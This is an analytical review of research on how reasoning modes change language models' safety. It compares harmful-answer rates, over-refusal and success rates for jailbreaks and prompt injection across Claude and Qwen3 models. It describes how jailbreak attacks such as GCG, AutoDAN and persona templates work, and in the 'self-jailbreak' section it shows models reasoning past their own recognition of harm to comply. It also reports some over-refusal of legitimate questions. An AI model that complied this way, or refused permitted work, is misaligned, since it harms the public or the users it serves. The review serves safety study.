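Thinking lowered the failure rate in all 15 comparisons, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.9. Failure rates were already low without thinking, so even the largest reduction was only about 1.5 percentage points.

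The error margins for the two modes overlap in four rows, including the August test of Opus 4.1, but a gap can still be meaningful when margins overlap. If the two results are independent and have margins a and b, the margin on their difference is √(a² + b²), which is smaller than a + b. For Opus 4.1 in August, that margin was 0.58 points and the observed gap was 0.61, so the result was borderline. The English-only gaps for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 fall within the combined margin. In November, Anthropic retested Opus 4.1 in six languages and found a similar gap of 0.56 points, well outside the much narrower margins of that test. Those margins may be too narrow if Anthropic calculated them as though translations of the same prompt were independent.

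The size of the benefit also depends on the prompts. For Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.5 in September, 2.9 in November and 1.8 in February. The jump in November was probably due to testing in six languages instead of only English. With thinking on, the failure rate barely changed, from 0.57% to 0.58%, but with thinking off, it doubled from 0.84% to 1.68%. If each language had equal weight and the English results hadn't changed, the failure rate in the other five languages was about 1.8% without thinking and 0.6% with it. Opus 4.1, however, did slightly better in six languages than in English alone, in both modes.

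Anthropic found that most of the remaining harmful replies in its May tests came from requests with subtle harmful intent, where the model responded helpfully without detecting that intent. Reasoning before answering gives a model more opportunity to detect it, which may partly explain why thinking helps. Thinking also helped outside biology. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 with extra safeguards that blocked every harmful reply to the biology prompts, the overall failure rate was still 1.61% without thinking and 0.87% with it.

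The grader is a weak point in this evidence. Anthropic describes it as an automatic system that grades replies by policy area, but gives no error rate. With failure rates near 1%, a few grading mistakes per thousand replies could noticeably change the ratios. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the grader's input includes the reasoning trace. If it does, and a harmful trace counts as a failure, the true benefit for final answers is at least as large as the benefit in the table.

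### Why both error rates can fall together

If a model refuses every request it rates as more dangerous than some cutoff, lowering the cutoff makes it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Raising the cutoff makes it answer more of both. Moving the cutoff can't reduce both kinds of error, so a model that answers fewer harmful requests and also refuses fewer harmless ones must have become better at telling them apart.

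In May 2025, turning thinking on lowered Sonnet 4's failure rate from 1.41% to 0.60% and its over-refusal rate from 0.43% to 0.03%. The pattern was the same in the September retest. Most of the other models also improved on both measures, but their over-refusal rates were often too low for the difference to mean much. Opus 4's, for example, fell from 0.12% to 0.02%, with overlapping margins of error. By contrast, none of the open-weight models that Ri and colleagues tested improved on both measures.

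Opus 4.5 is the exception among the Claude models. Thinking halved its failure rate in November 2025 but raised its over-refusal rate from 0.18% to 0.27%. Anthropic traced the increase mainly to legitimate questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, where reasoning sometimes made the model more cautious. Over-refusal was again higher with thinking in the February retest, at 0.93% against 0.74% without it. Some of Opus 4.5's apparent safety gain on these prompts may come from greater caution.

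Anthropic's first tests of a hybrid model also fit the table poorly. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that harmful final answers were about equally likely with thinking on and off, but the retest in the table, three months later, found five times as many without thinking. The original tests included jailbreaks, dual-use requests and long conversations, while the retest used plain requests. This difference is not a fully satisfying explanation, because a later jailbreak test of the same model, described below, found a threefold gap. Anthropic also published no rates for the original tests, and it may have regarded two very low ones as similar.

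The card for 3.7 Sonnet also has evidence that thinking can increase over-refusal on borderline requests. Anthropic had a different model answer each prompt several times, as helpfully as possible. A refusal by 3.7 Sonnet counted as unnecessary if at least one of those replies had answered the request without breaking policy. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), an earlier model without a thinking mode, 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals with thinking off and 31% fewer with it on. If both figures use the same baseline, 3.7 Sonnet made about 25% more unnecessary refusals with thinking on than with it off (0.69 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.25). On the plainly harmless requests in the May test, 3.7 Sonnet refused less with thinking on.

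### Disguised harmful requests and elaborate harmless ones

By late 2025 the basic tests had become too easy to distinguish well between models, so Anthropic built a harder version for the Opus 4.6 card. It used 70,000 harmful and 70,000 harmless prompts, all model-generated and in English. Anthropic made many of the harmful requests less explicit. For example, it removed the stated aim of sex work from a request for help recruiting vulnerable teenagers through social media. It gave the harmless requests elaborate justifications or an academic setting, which can make an innocent question look suspicious.

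| Model | Failures, off | Failures, on | Over-refusal, off | Over-refusal, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56% | 1.65% | 11.69% | 5.32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.95% | 1.81% | 7.15% | 4.87% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.87% | 0.58% | 0.95% | 0.71% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.75% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

Both Opus models still improved on both measures, but Haiku 4.5 gave almost twice as many harmful replies with thinking on. The margins of error on its two failure rates are below 0.1 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Haiku 4.5 also refused fewer harmless requests, which suggests that thinking made it more willing to answer overall.

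Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, provides a rough check. Its measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(harmless response rate) − z(over-refusal rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. Moving the cutoff leaves d′ unchanged, while telling the two kinds of request apart more accurately raises it. For Haiku 4.5, d′ is about 3.8 in both modes, so nearly all of the change looks like a shift in the cutoff. For Sonnet 4.5, d′ rises from 3.3 to 3.7. Thinking more than halved its over-refusals while its failure rate barely changed. The calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions and treats every harmless reply to a harmful request as a refusal, so the exact values don't matter much.

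In Anthropic's example of an over-refusal, a medical student explains at length that a supervisor has assigned a presentation on chemical exposure, then asks which symptoms doctors look for. Sonnet 4.5 declined, saying the detailed background might be an attempt to appear legitimate. Opus 4.6 answered. Anthropic does not say which mode produced either reply, but a model that reasons first could plausibly identify the question itself as harmless.

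The same habit could make a model too trusting when a harmful request has an innocent framing. In a trace in the 3.7 Sonnet card, the model considers a jailbroken request for code that steals login cookies from a website's visitors, reasons that this is a legitimate educational topic, and writes the full code. The trace shows how reasoning can lead a model towards compliance, but one example can't explain the results for Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic doesn't explain them.

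### Jailbreaks and longer conversations

The two modes differ most on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks. For the May 2025 card, Anthropic used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) without safety training to turn harmful prompts into jailbreaks with various known techniques. Anthropic then tested each model on these jailbreaks with thinking off and on.

The "best score" is the percentage of prompts for which at least one jailbreak succeeded, so lower is safer. It represents an attacker who tries every technique, so it is much higher than the success rate of a typical attempt. If ten techniques each independently worked 2% of the time, at least one would succeed on about 18% of prompts (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Anthropic also reports the average success rate of the three most effective techniques for each prompt.

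| Model | Best score, off | Best score, on | Ratio | Top-three average, off | Top-three average, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | 31.95% | 10.22% | 3.1 | 8.09% | 4.05% |
| Opus 4 | 18.21% | 2.24% | 8.1 | 7.14% | 1.17% |
| Sonnet 4 | 6.71% | 2.24% | 3.0 | 2.66% | 1.38% |

Anthropic gives no error margins for this test, but the best scores all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 313, which is probably the size of the set. If so, thinking reduced the number of prompts that could be jailbroken from 100 to 32 for 3.7 Sonnet, from 57 to 7 for Opus 4 and from 21 to 7 for Sonnet 4. Chance would rarely produce even the smallest of these differences.

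With thinking on, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had the same best score. Opus 4 has the larger ratio because it was much easier to jailbreak without thinking. A weaker non-thinking mode therefore raises the ratio just as a stronger thinking mode does.

The attacks used common techniques from published research, and Anthropic cautions that the results apply only to the jailbreaks in the set. Reasoning first may help a model recognise familiar tricks, but prompts designed to mislead the reasoning could produce a different result. The later system cards that report the modes separately have no StrongREJECT section, so this evidence covers only three models, all from the first half of 2025.

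The evidence for longer conversations is even weaker. Anthropic reports in the May card that extended thinking helped models make safer decisions in complex exchanges, particularly in handling cybersecurity and recognising signs of self-harm. The finding comes from thousands of conversations, some generated automatically and some written by policy experts. People reviewed the ones that an initial screening flagged as possible violations. Anthropic published no rates for either mode, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit was.

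Anthropic later made these tests more systematic but did not report results separately for each mode. For Opus 4.6, it ran 98 scenarios ten times each, across ten areas of risk. The score for suicide and self-harm across both modes was 82%, with a margin of error of 11 points. Splitting those conversations by mode would have widened the margin, so separate scores might not have revealed much.

### Hidden instructions and outside testing

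Anthropic also compared the modes on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model handles for a user, such as a web page or an email. The user's request is harmless, so resisting the attack is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. The results show how much the effect of thinking can depend on the attacker.

The table gives the success rates of individual attempts from the Opus 4.6 card, before Anthropic added external safeguards.

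| Model | Coding, off | Coding, on | Computer use, off | Computer use, on | Browser, off | Browser, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% | 18.3% | 19.0% | 41.8% | 16.23% | 20.45% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 35.4% | 28.0% | 5.06% | 6.40% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 0.49% | 0.29% |

Thinking made both 4.5 models less vulnerable to attacks in coding but somewhat more vulnerable in a browser. In computer use, where the model operates a graphical desktop, attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than twice as often with thinking on. Changing the attacker reversed this apparent effect. Three months earlier, Anthropic had tested the same model with a different version of the same automated attacker and measured a success rate of 14.2% with thinking and 28.4% without.

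The automated attacker learns from its failures, so Anthropic also measured how often it succeeded within 200 attempts. In the newer computer-use test, the attacker achieved 78.6% of its goals when Opus 4.6 used thinking and 85.7% when it didn't. Those percentages match 11 and 12 goals out of 14, so the apparent advantage of thinking is a single goal.

Gray Swan, a security company that Anthropic works with, ran the closest thing to an independent comparison in these cards. It tested Opus 4.6 on a benchmark it developed with the UK AI Security Institute, using attacks that had worked on several models. Within 100 attempts, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic could not see the test scenarios or the model's replies, which limited its ability to find the cause. It notes that Opus 4.6 did not do worse with thinking on in any of its other injection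 tests. It also says that thinking had made earlier Claude models more resistant, but the browser results for both 4.5 models contradict this.

Gray Swan's result covers a different kind of attack and only 19 scenarios, so it doesn't overturn the findings on harmful requests, but it does show why outside testing matters. Anthropic wrote or commissioned the prompts for the harmful-request tests, built the grader and trained the models. It also ran many of the tests during training to find and fix weaknesses. This probably makes Claude look safer than it would on unfamiliar prompts. It's less clear that it would favor thinking mode, but only testers with their own prompts and graders could settle that.

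### Results that combine the modes

The Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 still reports results for the two modes separately for harmful and harmless requests. By the end of June, Anthropic had stopped doing this. Its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 combines both modes in the results for Sonnet and Opus models, whose thinking can be switched on or off, and gives thinking-only results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which always have thinking enabled.

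Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, follows the same approach for the programming interface. There, Opus 5 had a combined failure rate of 3.66%, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5 with thinking only. Part of that difference could come from including non-thinking replies only for Opus 5.

The combined rate doesn't show the gap between the modes. If both had equal weight, a rate of 3.66% could have come from Opus 5 failing equally often in each, or from it failing about 4.9% of the time without thinking and 2.4% with it. Anthropic also gives a thinking-only failure rate of 1.46% for Opus 5 on claude.ai, its consumer service. But that version has a system prompt with extra safety instructions, so comparing its rate with the combined rate would not isolate the effect of thinking.

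Separate results for the two modes would have been more informative for the models in the two mid-2026 cards than for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 failed on less than 0.5% of plain harmful requests in either mode, which left little room for a difference. The later models failed on roughly 2.5 to 4%, whether because the prompts had become harder or because the models answered more readily.

Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 still have a switch, so outside researchers could run the comparison that Anthropic's newer cards leave out.

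## Direct harmful requests to open-weight models in each mode

With thinking on, Claude models gave fewer harmful replies to direct harmful requests. In most tests of open-weight models, thinking led to more harmful replies, especially for Alibaba's Qwen3. The increase is often only a few percentage points, and researchers disagree about how it varies with model size.

### Qwen3 at four sizes

In the most thorough comparison, Latif and colleagues had each of four Qwen3 models answer 1,636 harmful requests once in each mode. Of these requests, 1,200 came from AILuminate and 436 were undisguised requests from SorryBench. Claude Haiku judged all the final answers, Llama Guard 2 also judged those to the AILuminate requests, and SorryBench's own judge also scored those to the SorryBench requests. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge counted as unsafe or compliant.

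| Model | Haiku, off | Haiku, on | Gap | Llama Guard 2, off | Llama Guard 2, on | Gap | SorryBench judge, off | SorryBench judge, on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +5.7 | 20.1 | 33.3 | +13.2 | 68.8 | 82.8 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.1 | 9.3 | 21.8 | +12.5 | 50.6 | 72.8 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +2.5 | 4.3 | 10.1 | +5.8 | 31.3 | 53.2 | +21.9 |
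| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 | 3.6 | 9.1 | +5.5 | 37.1 | 58.6 | +21.5 |

Thinking raised the rate in all 12 comparisons. To check whether Haiku's results could be due to chance, Latif and colleagues looked only at requests that a model had answered in both modes. They then repeated the comparison, also counting unsafe traces.

| Model | Requests answered in both modes | Gap in unsafe answers (95% interval) | p-value | Gap when traces count |
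|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,607 | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) | below 0.001 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,624 | +9.2 (7.1 to 11.4) | below 0.001 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,604 | +3.2 (1.5 to 4.9) | below 0.001 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,626 | +1.7 (0.1 to 3.4) | 0.0535 | +5.2 |

The effect on final answers is clear for the three smaller Qwen3 models and borderline for Qwen3-8B, whose interval only just excludes zero even though its p-value is above 0.05. Latif and colleagues also ran two similar tests on OLMo models. A standard correction for all six tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, and the three smaller Qwen3 models would still meet it.

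Missing answers make little difference. Even if they all counted as safe, the gap for Qwen3-0.6B would shrink only from 5.7 points to 4.8.

It's harder to tell whether the problem shrinks as models grow. The gap measured by Haiku is much smaller at 4B and 8B than at 1.7B, but the gap measured by SorryBench's judge stays at about 22 points across all three sizes. Llama Guard's gap shrinks in percentage points but grows as a ratio, from 1.7 times the non-thinking rate at 0.6B to 2.5 times at 8B. Latif and colleagues also compressed the weights of the 4B and 8B models to 4 bits, while running the 0.6B and 1.7B models at 16 bits. This doesn't bias the comparison between modes, since both modes used the same weights. But Haiku's gap falls most sharply between 1.7B and 4B, where the compression begins, so compression may explain part of that drop.

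Unsafe answers can follow safe traces. Haiku flagged 15.5% of Qwen3-8B's traces and 20.0% of its answers as unsafe. Combining the reported rates shows that about two fifths of the unsafe answers followed a trace that Haiku rated safe. Monitoring only this model's traces would therefore miss many harmful answers.

### Conflicting results on model size

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of thinking on safety varied with the size of the Qwen3 model. Thinking made the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, less safe. It made mid-sized models safer, as they refused more often and gave less harmful and less usable answers. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, gave riskier answers with thinking on.

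The researchers attribute the result for Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model, to an "always-help" tendency, in which it treats a malicious goal as a legitimate premise and works towards it. Harmful content made up 17% of the tokens in its reasoning traces, against 2 to 5% for the Qwen3 models from 8 to 32 billion parameters. It inferred the user's intent before proposing a safe alternative in only 71% of traces, against 88 to 93% for those models. By these measures it reasons less safely than the smaller models, but that doesn't explain why it would be safer without reasoning.

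Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful queries. Thinking raised the rate of harmful answers at all three sizes, from 35.4% to 41.4% at 8B, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32B. If the replies are independent, each gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 14B gap is only just distinguishable from zero, while the 32B gap is far larger than the margin.

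The 2,000 queries came from WildJailbreak, a synthetic collection of 262,000 examples, and were probably jailbreaks rather than plain requests. Mao and colleagues don't specify which part of the collection they came from, but two details suggest they were jailbreaks. In another test, the same three models gave harmful replies to 34 to 39% of 250 prompts from the collection's evaluation split, which the researchers describe as 2,213 jailbreak prompts. Those rates are close to the thinking-mode rates above. The researchers also describe failures in which a model is confused by complex or contradictory conditions in the prompt, which plain requests rarely contain.

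The three comparisons differ in almost every respect except the model family:

| | Latif and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 sizes | 0.6B to 8B | 0.6B to 235B | 8B to 32B |
| Requests | 1,636, undisguised | 1,128, at three levels of risk | 2,000, probably jailbreaks |
| Main judge | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
| Measure | Share of unsafe answers | Average risk and usability of answers, share without a refusal phrase | Share of harmful answers |
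| Effect of thinking | Less safe at every size | Less safe at 0.6B and 235B, safer in between | Less safe at every size |

The two studies that measured the share of harmful answers have only one model size in common, 8B. At that size, Latif and colleagues found a gap between modes of 1.7 percentage points with Haiku as the judge and 5.5 points with Llama Guard 2, while Mao and colleagues found a gap of 6.0 points with Llama Guard 3. The two Llama Guard gaps are close in percentage points, although the underlying rates are very different, so the studies don't really conflict.

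The benefit that Gao and colleagues found for mid-sized models is harder to reconcile with the other results, but their scoring could explain part of it. GPT-4o rated the risk of each answer from 0 to 3, and the average rating can fall even as unsafe answers become more common. For example, if 10% of non-thinking answers were unsafe and all of those scored 3, while 14% of thinking answers were unsafe and all of those scored 2, thinking would lower the average from 0.30 to 0.28.

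Their refusal measure searches each answer for set phrases, so a harmful answer that comes with a warning could count as a refusal. This could inflate the refusal rate in thinking mode, but it wouldn't affect GPT-4o's ratings, which also improved.

The requests also differ, as Gao and colleagues chose theirs from a pool of 24,750 to balance low, medium and high risk. In their labelling instructions, they define low-risk queries as ones that seem "curiosity-driven and academic". Thinking could make a model more careful on such borderline questions without making it better at refusing clearly harmful requests. This is a guess, because Gao and colleagues don't break down the comparison between modes by risk level.

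Size is also confounded with training, since only the 32B and 235B hybrids went through all four of Alibaba's training stages. These are also the models in which Mao and colleagues found the largest increase and Gao and colleagues found harm at the top of the range. The apparent effect of size could therefore come from the training method. However, Qwen3-32B gave some of the safest thinking-mode answers in Gao and colleagues' tests, which fits this explanation poorly.

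Both studies that tested the smallest model found it less safe with thinking, making the evidence strongest at that size. From 8B to 32B, more of the evidence points to thinking reducing safety than improving it. Li and colleagues also found more unsafe final answers with thinking at both 8B and 32B on SorryBench, where most prompts were disguised. For the 235B model, the evidence that thinking reduces safety comes mainly from Gao and colleagues. Since the weights are public, testing every size with the same plain requests and the same two or three judges could largely settle the question.

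### Ten hybrid models on three standard test sets

Li and colleagues tested ten hybrid models, five of which were Qwen3 models. The others were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Seed-OSS-36B, GLM-4.5-Air and openPangu-Embedded-7B, a small model from Huawei. Three of the test sets consisted of direct requests without added jailbreaks: 520 from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. The models tended to be less safe with thinking on in all three sets.

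This extends the pattern beyond Qwen3, but it's weaker evidence than it looks, because these rates count unsafe traces as well as unsafe answers. SorryBench is the only benchmark for which Li and colleagues published separate figures for answers. On the three sets of direct requests, final answers may have differed little between modes.

Despite the general tendency, not every model has a serious problem. With its thinking set to the minimum, gpt-oss-120b was almost perfectly safe on all three sets. More thinking could hardly make it safer, so the comparison could mostly show whether thinking introduces new failures.

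Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, newer Alibaba releases that each have separate Thinking and Instruct models. Without an attack, the Thinking versions were more vulnerable than the Instruct versions, though differences in training could explain this.

### How a model reasons its way to compliance

Mao and colleagues found that when a thinking model gives a harmful reply, it has usually noticed the harm in the request rather than overlooked it while concentrating on how to fulfil the request. They divided each reasoning trace into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it and choosing how to respond. They used Llama Guard to judge whether the final reply was harmful, and another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge whether the first stage had explicitly identified the risk.

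Mao and colleagues use the term "self-jailbreak" for cases where a model identifies a request as harmful, then overrides its own judgment and complies. In their example, a user asks how to build a bomb. The model notes that the request is dangerous, then reasons that the user could be a student and decides to answer. Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, a model that always reasons. In the remaining cases, the model never identified the harm.

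The researchers read traces by hand and sorted self-jailbreaks into three types. They then measured how common each type was in five models: DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model distilled from it, and three sizes of Qwen3.

- Warning, 57 to 59% of cases: the model assumes that a disclaimer makes it acceptable to answer.
- Benign reframing, 37 to 41%: the model reinterprets a malicious request as innocent, for example as educational or theoretical.
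- Logical fallacies, 2 to 5%: the model gets lost in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt and wrongly concludes that it may answer.

The proportions barely change from model to model. The automatic labels seem fairly reliable, since they correlated with two human experts' labels at 0.83 and 0.85. The experts and the automatic classifier disagreed mainly over whether a case was benign reframing or a logical fallacy.

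In *SafeRBench*, Gao and colleagues found that, across 19 reasoning models, those that more often inferred the user's intent gave much less risky answers, with a rank correlation of about −0.95. This is compatible with the account above. A model that rarely notices harm will comply often. If a model nearly always notices harm, most of its remaining failures will come from complying despite recognizing the harm.

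Self-jailbreak describes how thinking models fail, but it doesn't show that thinking caused the failures. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 41.5% of the 2,000 queries with thinking on and 30.9% with it off, a gap of 10.6 points. If four fifths of its thinking-mode failures were self-jailbreaks, those made up about 33% of all thinking-mode replies, or about three times the gap. Unless thinking also prevented many other failures, most self-jailbreaks must have happened on queries that the model would have answered harmfully without thinking, and the trace may only reveal a decision it would have made anyway.

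A better test would run each query in both modes and examine the traces only where the model refused without thinking but complied with it. Mao and colleagues don't report those cases separately. Still, their finding narrows down the possible causes. Teaching a model to recognise more kinds of harm would do little to prevent failures in which it has already recognised the harm.

### Retraining the step that fails

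Mao and colleagues therefore tried to correct the reasoning that comes after the model identifies a risk. Their method, Chain-of-Guardrail, begins with the model's own traces on about 15,000 harmful queries from public datasets. A classifier labels each trace with its type of self-jailbreak, if any. The model then repairs the trace in one of two ways, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the results.

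In the first version, Safety Recomposition, the model keeps the part of the trace that identifies the risk and rewrites the analysis and the plan for responding. In the second, Safety Backtrack, it keeps the whole trace and adds a passage that checks and corrects the faulty reasoning. Training on the complete text would also teach the model to reproduce the faulty reasoning, so Safety Backtrack trains it only on the added passage and the final answer.

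The table shows the percentage of prompts that got a harmful reply, for SorryBench's 440 plain requests and 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT. Reasoning is the average score on four tests of science, mathematics and coding.

| Model | Version | SorryBench | StrongREJECT | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 45.45 | 13.62 | 81.28 |
| | Safety Recomposition | 13.18 | 1.89 | 79.89 |
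| | Safety Backtrack | 16.14 | 1.45 | 80.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 45.68 | 12.44 | 83.60 |
| | Safety Recomposition | 8.18 | 2.09 | 83.21 |
| | Safety Backtrack | 11.14 | 0.97 | 83.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | Original | 48.18 | 12.25 | 85.77 |
| | Safety Recomposition | 7.27 | 1.10 | 84.91 |
| | Safety Backtrack | 14.77 | 1.68 | 83.57 |

Both versions removed most of the harmful replies and lowered the reasoning average by at most about 2 points. SafeKey, an earlier safety-training method, also made Qwen3-32B much safer, with harmful-reply rates of 20.00% on SorryBench and 0.32% on StrongREJECT, but the model's reasoning average fell to 75.00. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the whole text instead of only the corrected part, Safety Backtrack's harmful-reply rate on SorryBench rose from 16.14% to 23.64%.

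These improvements are much larger than the differences between modes. On the 250 WildJailbreak prompts, Safety Recomposition reduced Qwen3-32B's rate by 32 points, from 35.2% to 3.2%, while turning thinking off lowered it by 10.6 points on the larger sample. For someone who can retrain the model, better safety training looks far more useful than turning thinking off.

The training data was built entirely from harmful queries, so the model could have learned to refuse too readily. None of the nine tests that Mao and colleagues used would detect this, which leaves a large gap in the evidence for the method.

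### Over-refusal

None of these four studies reports over-refusal in each mode, even though Li and colleagues used XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts designed to look dangerous.

Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with more harmful and more harmless requests when it was thinking. This is the best available evidence that thinking makes the model more likely to answer requests in general. Such a shift would also fit the most common type of self-jailbreak, in which the model identifies the risk, adds a warning and answers anyway. If the shift holds at other model sizes, Qwen3's extra harmful answers in thinking mode come with fewer needless refusals.

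## Jailbreak prompts against Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models in each mode

Thinking usually makes Qwen3 a few percentage points less safe on plain requests, and jailbreaks can widen that gap to more than 20 points. In the StrongREJECT results for Claude, by contrast, thinking made jailbreaks much less likely to succeed. A few open-weight models also resist jailbreaks better with thinking on. There is much less evidence for DeepSeek's and Google's hybrid models.

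### Four attacks on Qwen3

Yang ran four published attacks on four sizes of Qwen3, with thinking on and off, using harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench.

- GCG adds a string of near-gibberish to the request. It finds the string by using the model's gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would affect the output.
- AutoDAN breeds readable prompts, often with a fictional framing, by repeatedly combining and altering earlier ones.
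- ICA, or in-context attack, puts an example before the request in which an assistant agrees to a different harmful request.
- Virtual Context inserts a special marker into the user's message so that the attacker's next words look like the model's own reply.

The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Attack | 0.6B, off | 0.6B, on | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 4B, off | 4B, on | 8B, off | 8B, on |
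|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | GCG | 73.3 | 90.2 | 5.6 | 33.3 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| | ICA | 95.0 | 97.3 | 75.6 | 55.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| | AutoDAN | 82.9 | 97.1 | 91.9 | 98.1 | 49.2 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 40.2 |
| | Virtual Context | 78.7 | 82.7 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| HarmBench | GCG | 79.5 | 88.0 | 26.0 | 47.5 | 18.5 | 25.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| | ICA | 91.0 | 92.0 | 62.5 | 55.5 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
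| | Virtual Context | 81.0 | 86.0 | 39.5 | 46.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 11.5 | 17.5 |

Thinking raised the success rate in 25 of these 28 comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on AdvBench, GCG's success rate rose from 0.8% to 9.2%, or from about 4 of the 520 prompts to 48. The rate for AutoDAN, the strongest attack on this model, rose from 22.9% to 40.2%. Qwen3-0.6B complied with most of the attacks even without thinking, so thinking could not raise the rate much.

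The clearest exception is ICA on Qwen3-1.7B, where thinking lowered the attack's success rate from 75.6% to 55.2% on AdvBench and from 62.5% to 55.5% on HarmBench. Yang doesn't explain this. The example in the attack shows an assistant complying at once, so writing a reasoning trace first might make the model less likely to copy it. But ICA worked slightly better with thinking at the other three sizes, so this can't be the whole explanation.

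### Weaknesses in Yang's comparison

The table omits AutoDAN on HarmBench because Yang's figures for that combination look like a copying error. Seven of the eight are identical to the AdvBench figures and the eighth differs by 0.1 points, even though the two benchmarks contain different requests. The AdvBench figures are probably the correct ones. For example, 82.9% matches 431 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, but no whole number out of HarmBench's stated 400 rounds to that rate.

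Yang's judges probably read traces as well as answers. They are instructed to count a reply as harmful if it discusses the request hypothetically without explicitly refusing, or if an ordinary reader might mistake it for usable advice. A trace that considers how a crime might work could easily meet that definition. In tests by Li and colleagues and by Latif and colleagues, counting traces added about 4 points to Qwen3-8B's gap between modes. That much could explain the whole gap for ICA or Virtual Context on AdvBench, but probably not the 17-point gap for AutoDAN.

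GCG and AutoDAN also tune their prompts to a particular model, and Yang doesn't say whether thinking was on or off during the tuning. An attack may work best in the mode it was tuned in.

The tests of commercial services have a similar problem. To save computation, Yang reused attacks that had already succeeded on the open models. If more of those successes came from thinking mode, where the attacks usually worked better, the reused prompts would be skewed towards attacks that exploit thinking. Judging by the percentages, each test probably used only about 120 prompts.

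Two of the services, Alibaba's qwen-plus and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash, let the programmer switch thinking on or off. Thinking raised the success rate in 12 of their 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in two. The largest increase was for GCG on qwen-plus, from 5.0% to 26.7% on HarmBench. The rate fell for AutoDAN on qwen-plus (from 38.3% to 29.2% on AdvBench) and for Virtual Context on Doubao (from 14.3% to 7.1% on HarmBench). Each decrease amounts to about ten prompts, so chance could explain both.

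For DeepSeek, Yang compared two different models, V3-0324 without thinking and R1-0528 with thinking, so differences in their results may not be due to thinking. AutoDAN succeeded on 38.3% of AdvBench prompts against V3-0324 and 70.8% against R1-0528. In the other seven comparisons, the two models were within 3.5 points of each other. Any evidence here that thinking makes DeepSeek more vulnerable therefore comes almost entirely from one attack on one benchmark.

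### Six ready-made jailbreak templates

A test with fixed templates avoids the tuning problem, because nobody adapts the prompts to either mode. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied six such templates to each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, making 3,120 prompts. (This Peking University group is separate from the Wang and colleagues who studied leaking reasoning.) Three of the templates give the model an amoral persona, one tells it to begin its answer agreeably, one forbids the usual words of refusal, and one disguises the request as poetry.

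The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B in both modes. The table gives the percentage of replies that their judge, Qwen3Guard, rated safe.

| Model | Requests | Safe, off | Safe, on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench, plain | 99.0 | 97.3 | −1.7 |
| | AdvBench, six templates | 75.6 | 52.0 | −23.6 |
| | HarmBench, six templates | 64.3 | 41.9 | −22.4 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | AdvBench, plain | 99.8 | 75.0 | −24.8 |
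| | AdvBench, six templates | 84.3 | 42.1 | −42.2 |

On plain requests, Qwen3-8B was almost as safe with thinking as without it. With the templates, the gap was more than 20 points, so a test with plain requests alone would have missed most of the difference. The gap also depends heavily on the type of attack. Mao and colleagues found a gap of only 6 points for the same model on prompts that were probably jailbreaks.

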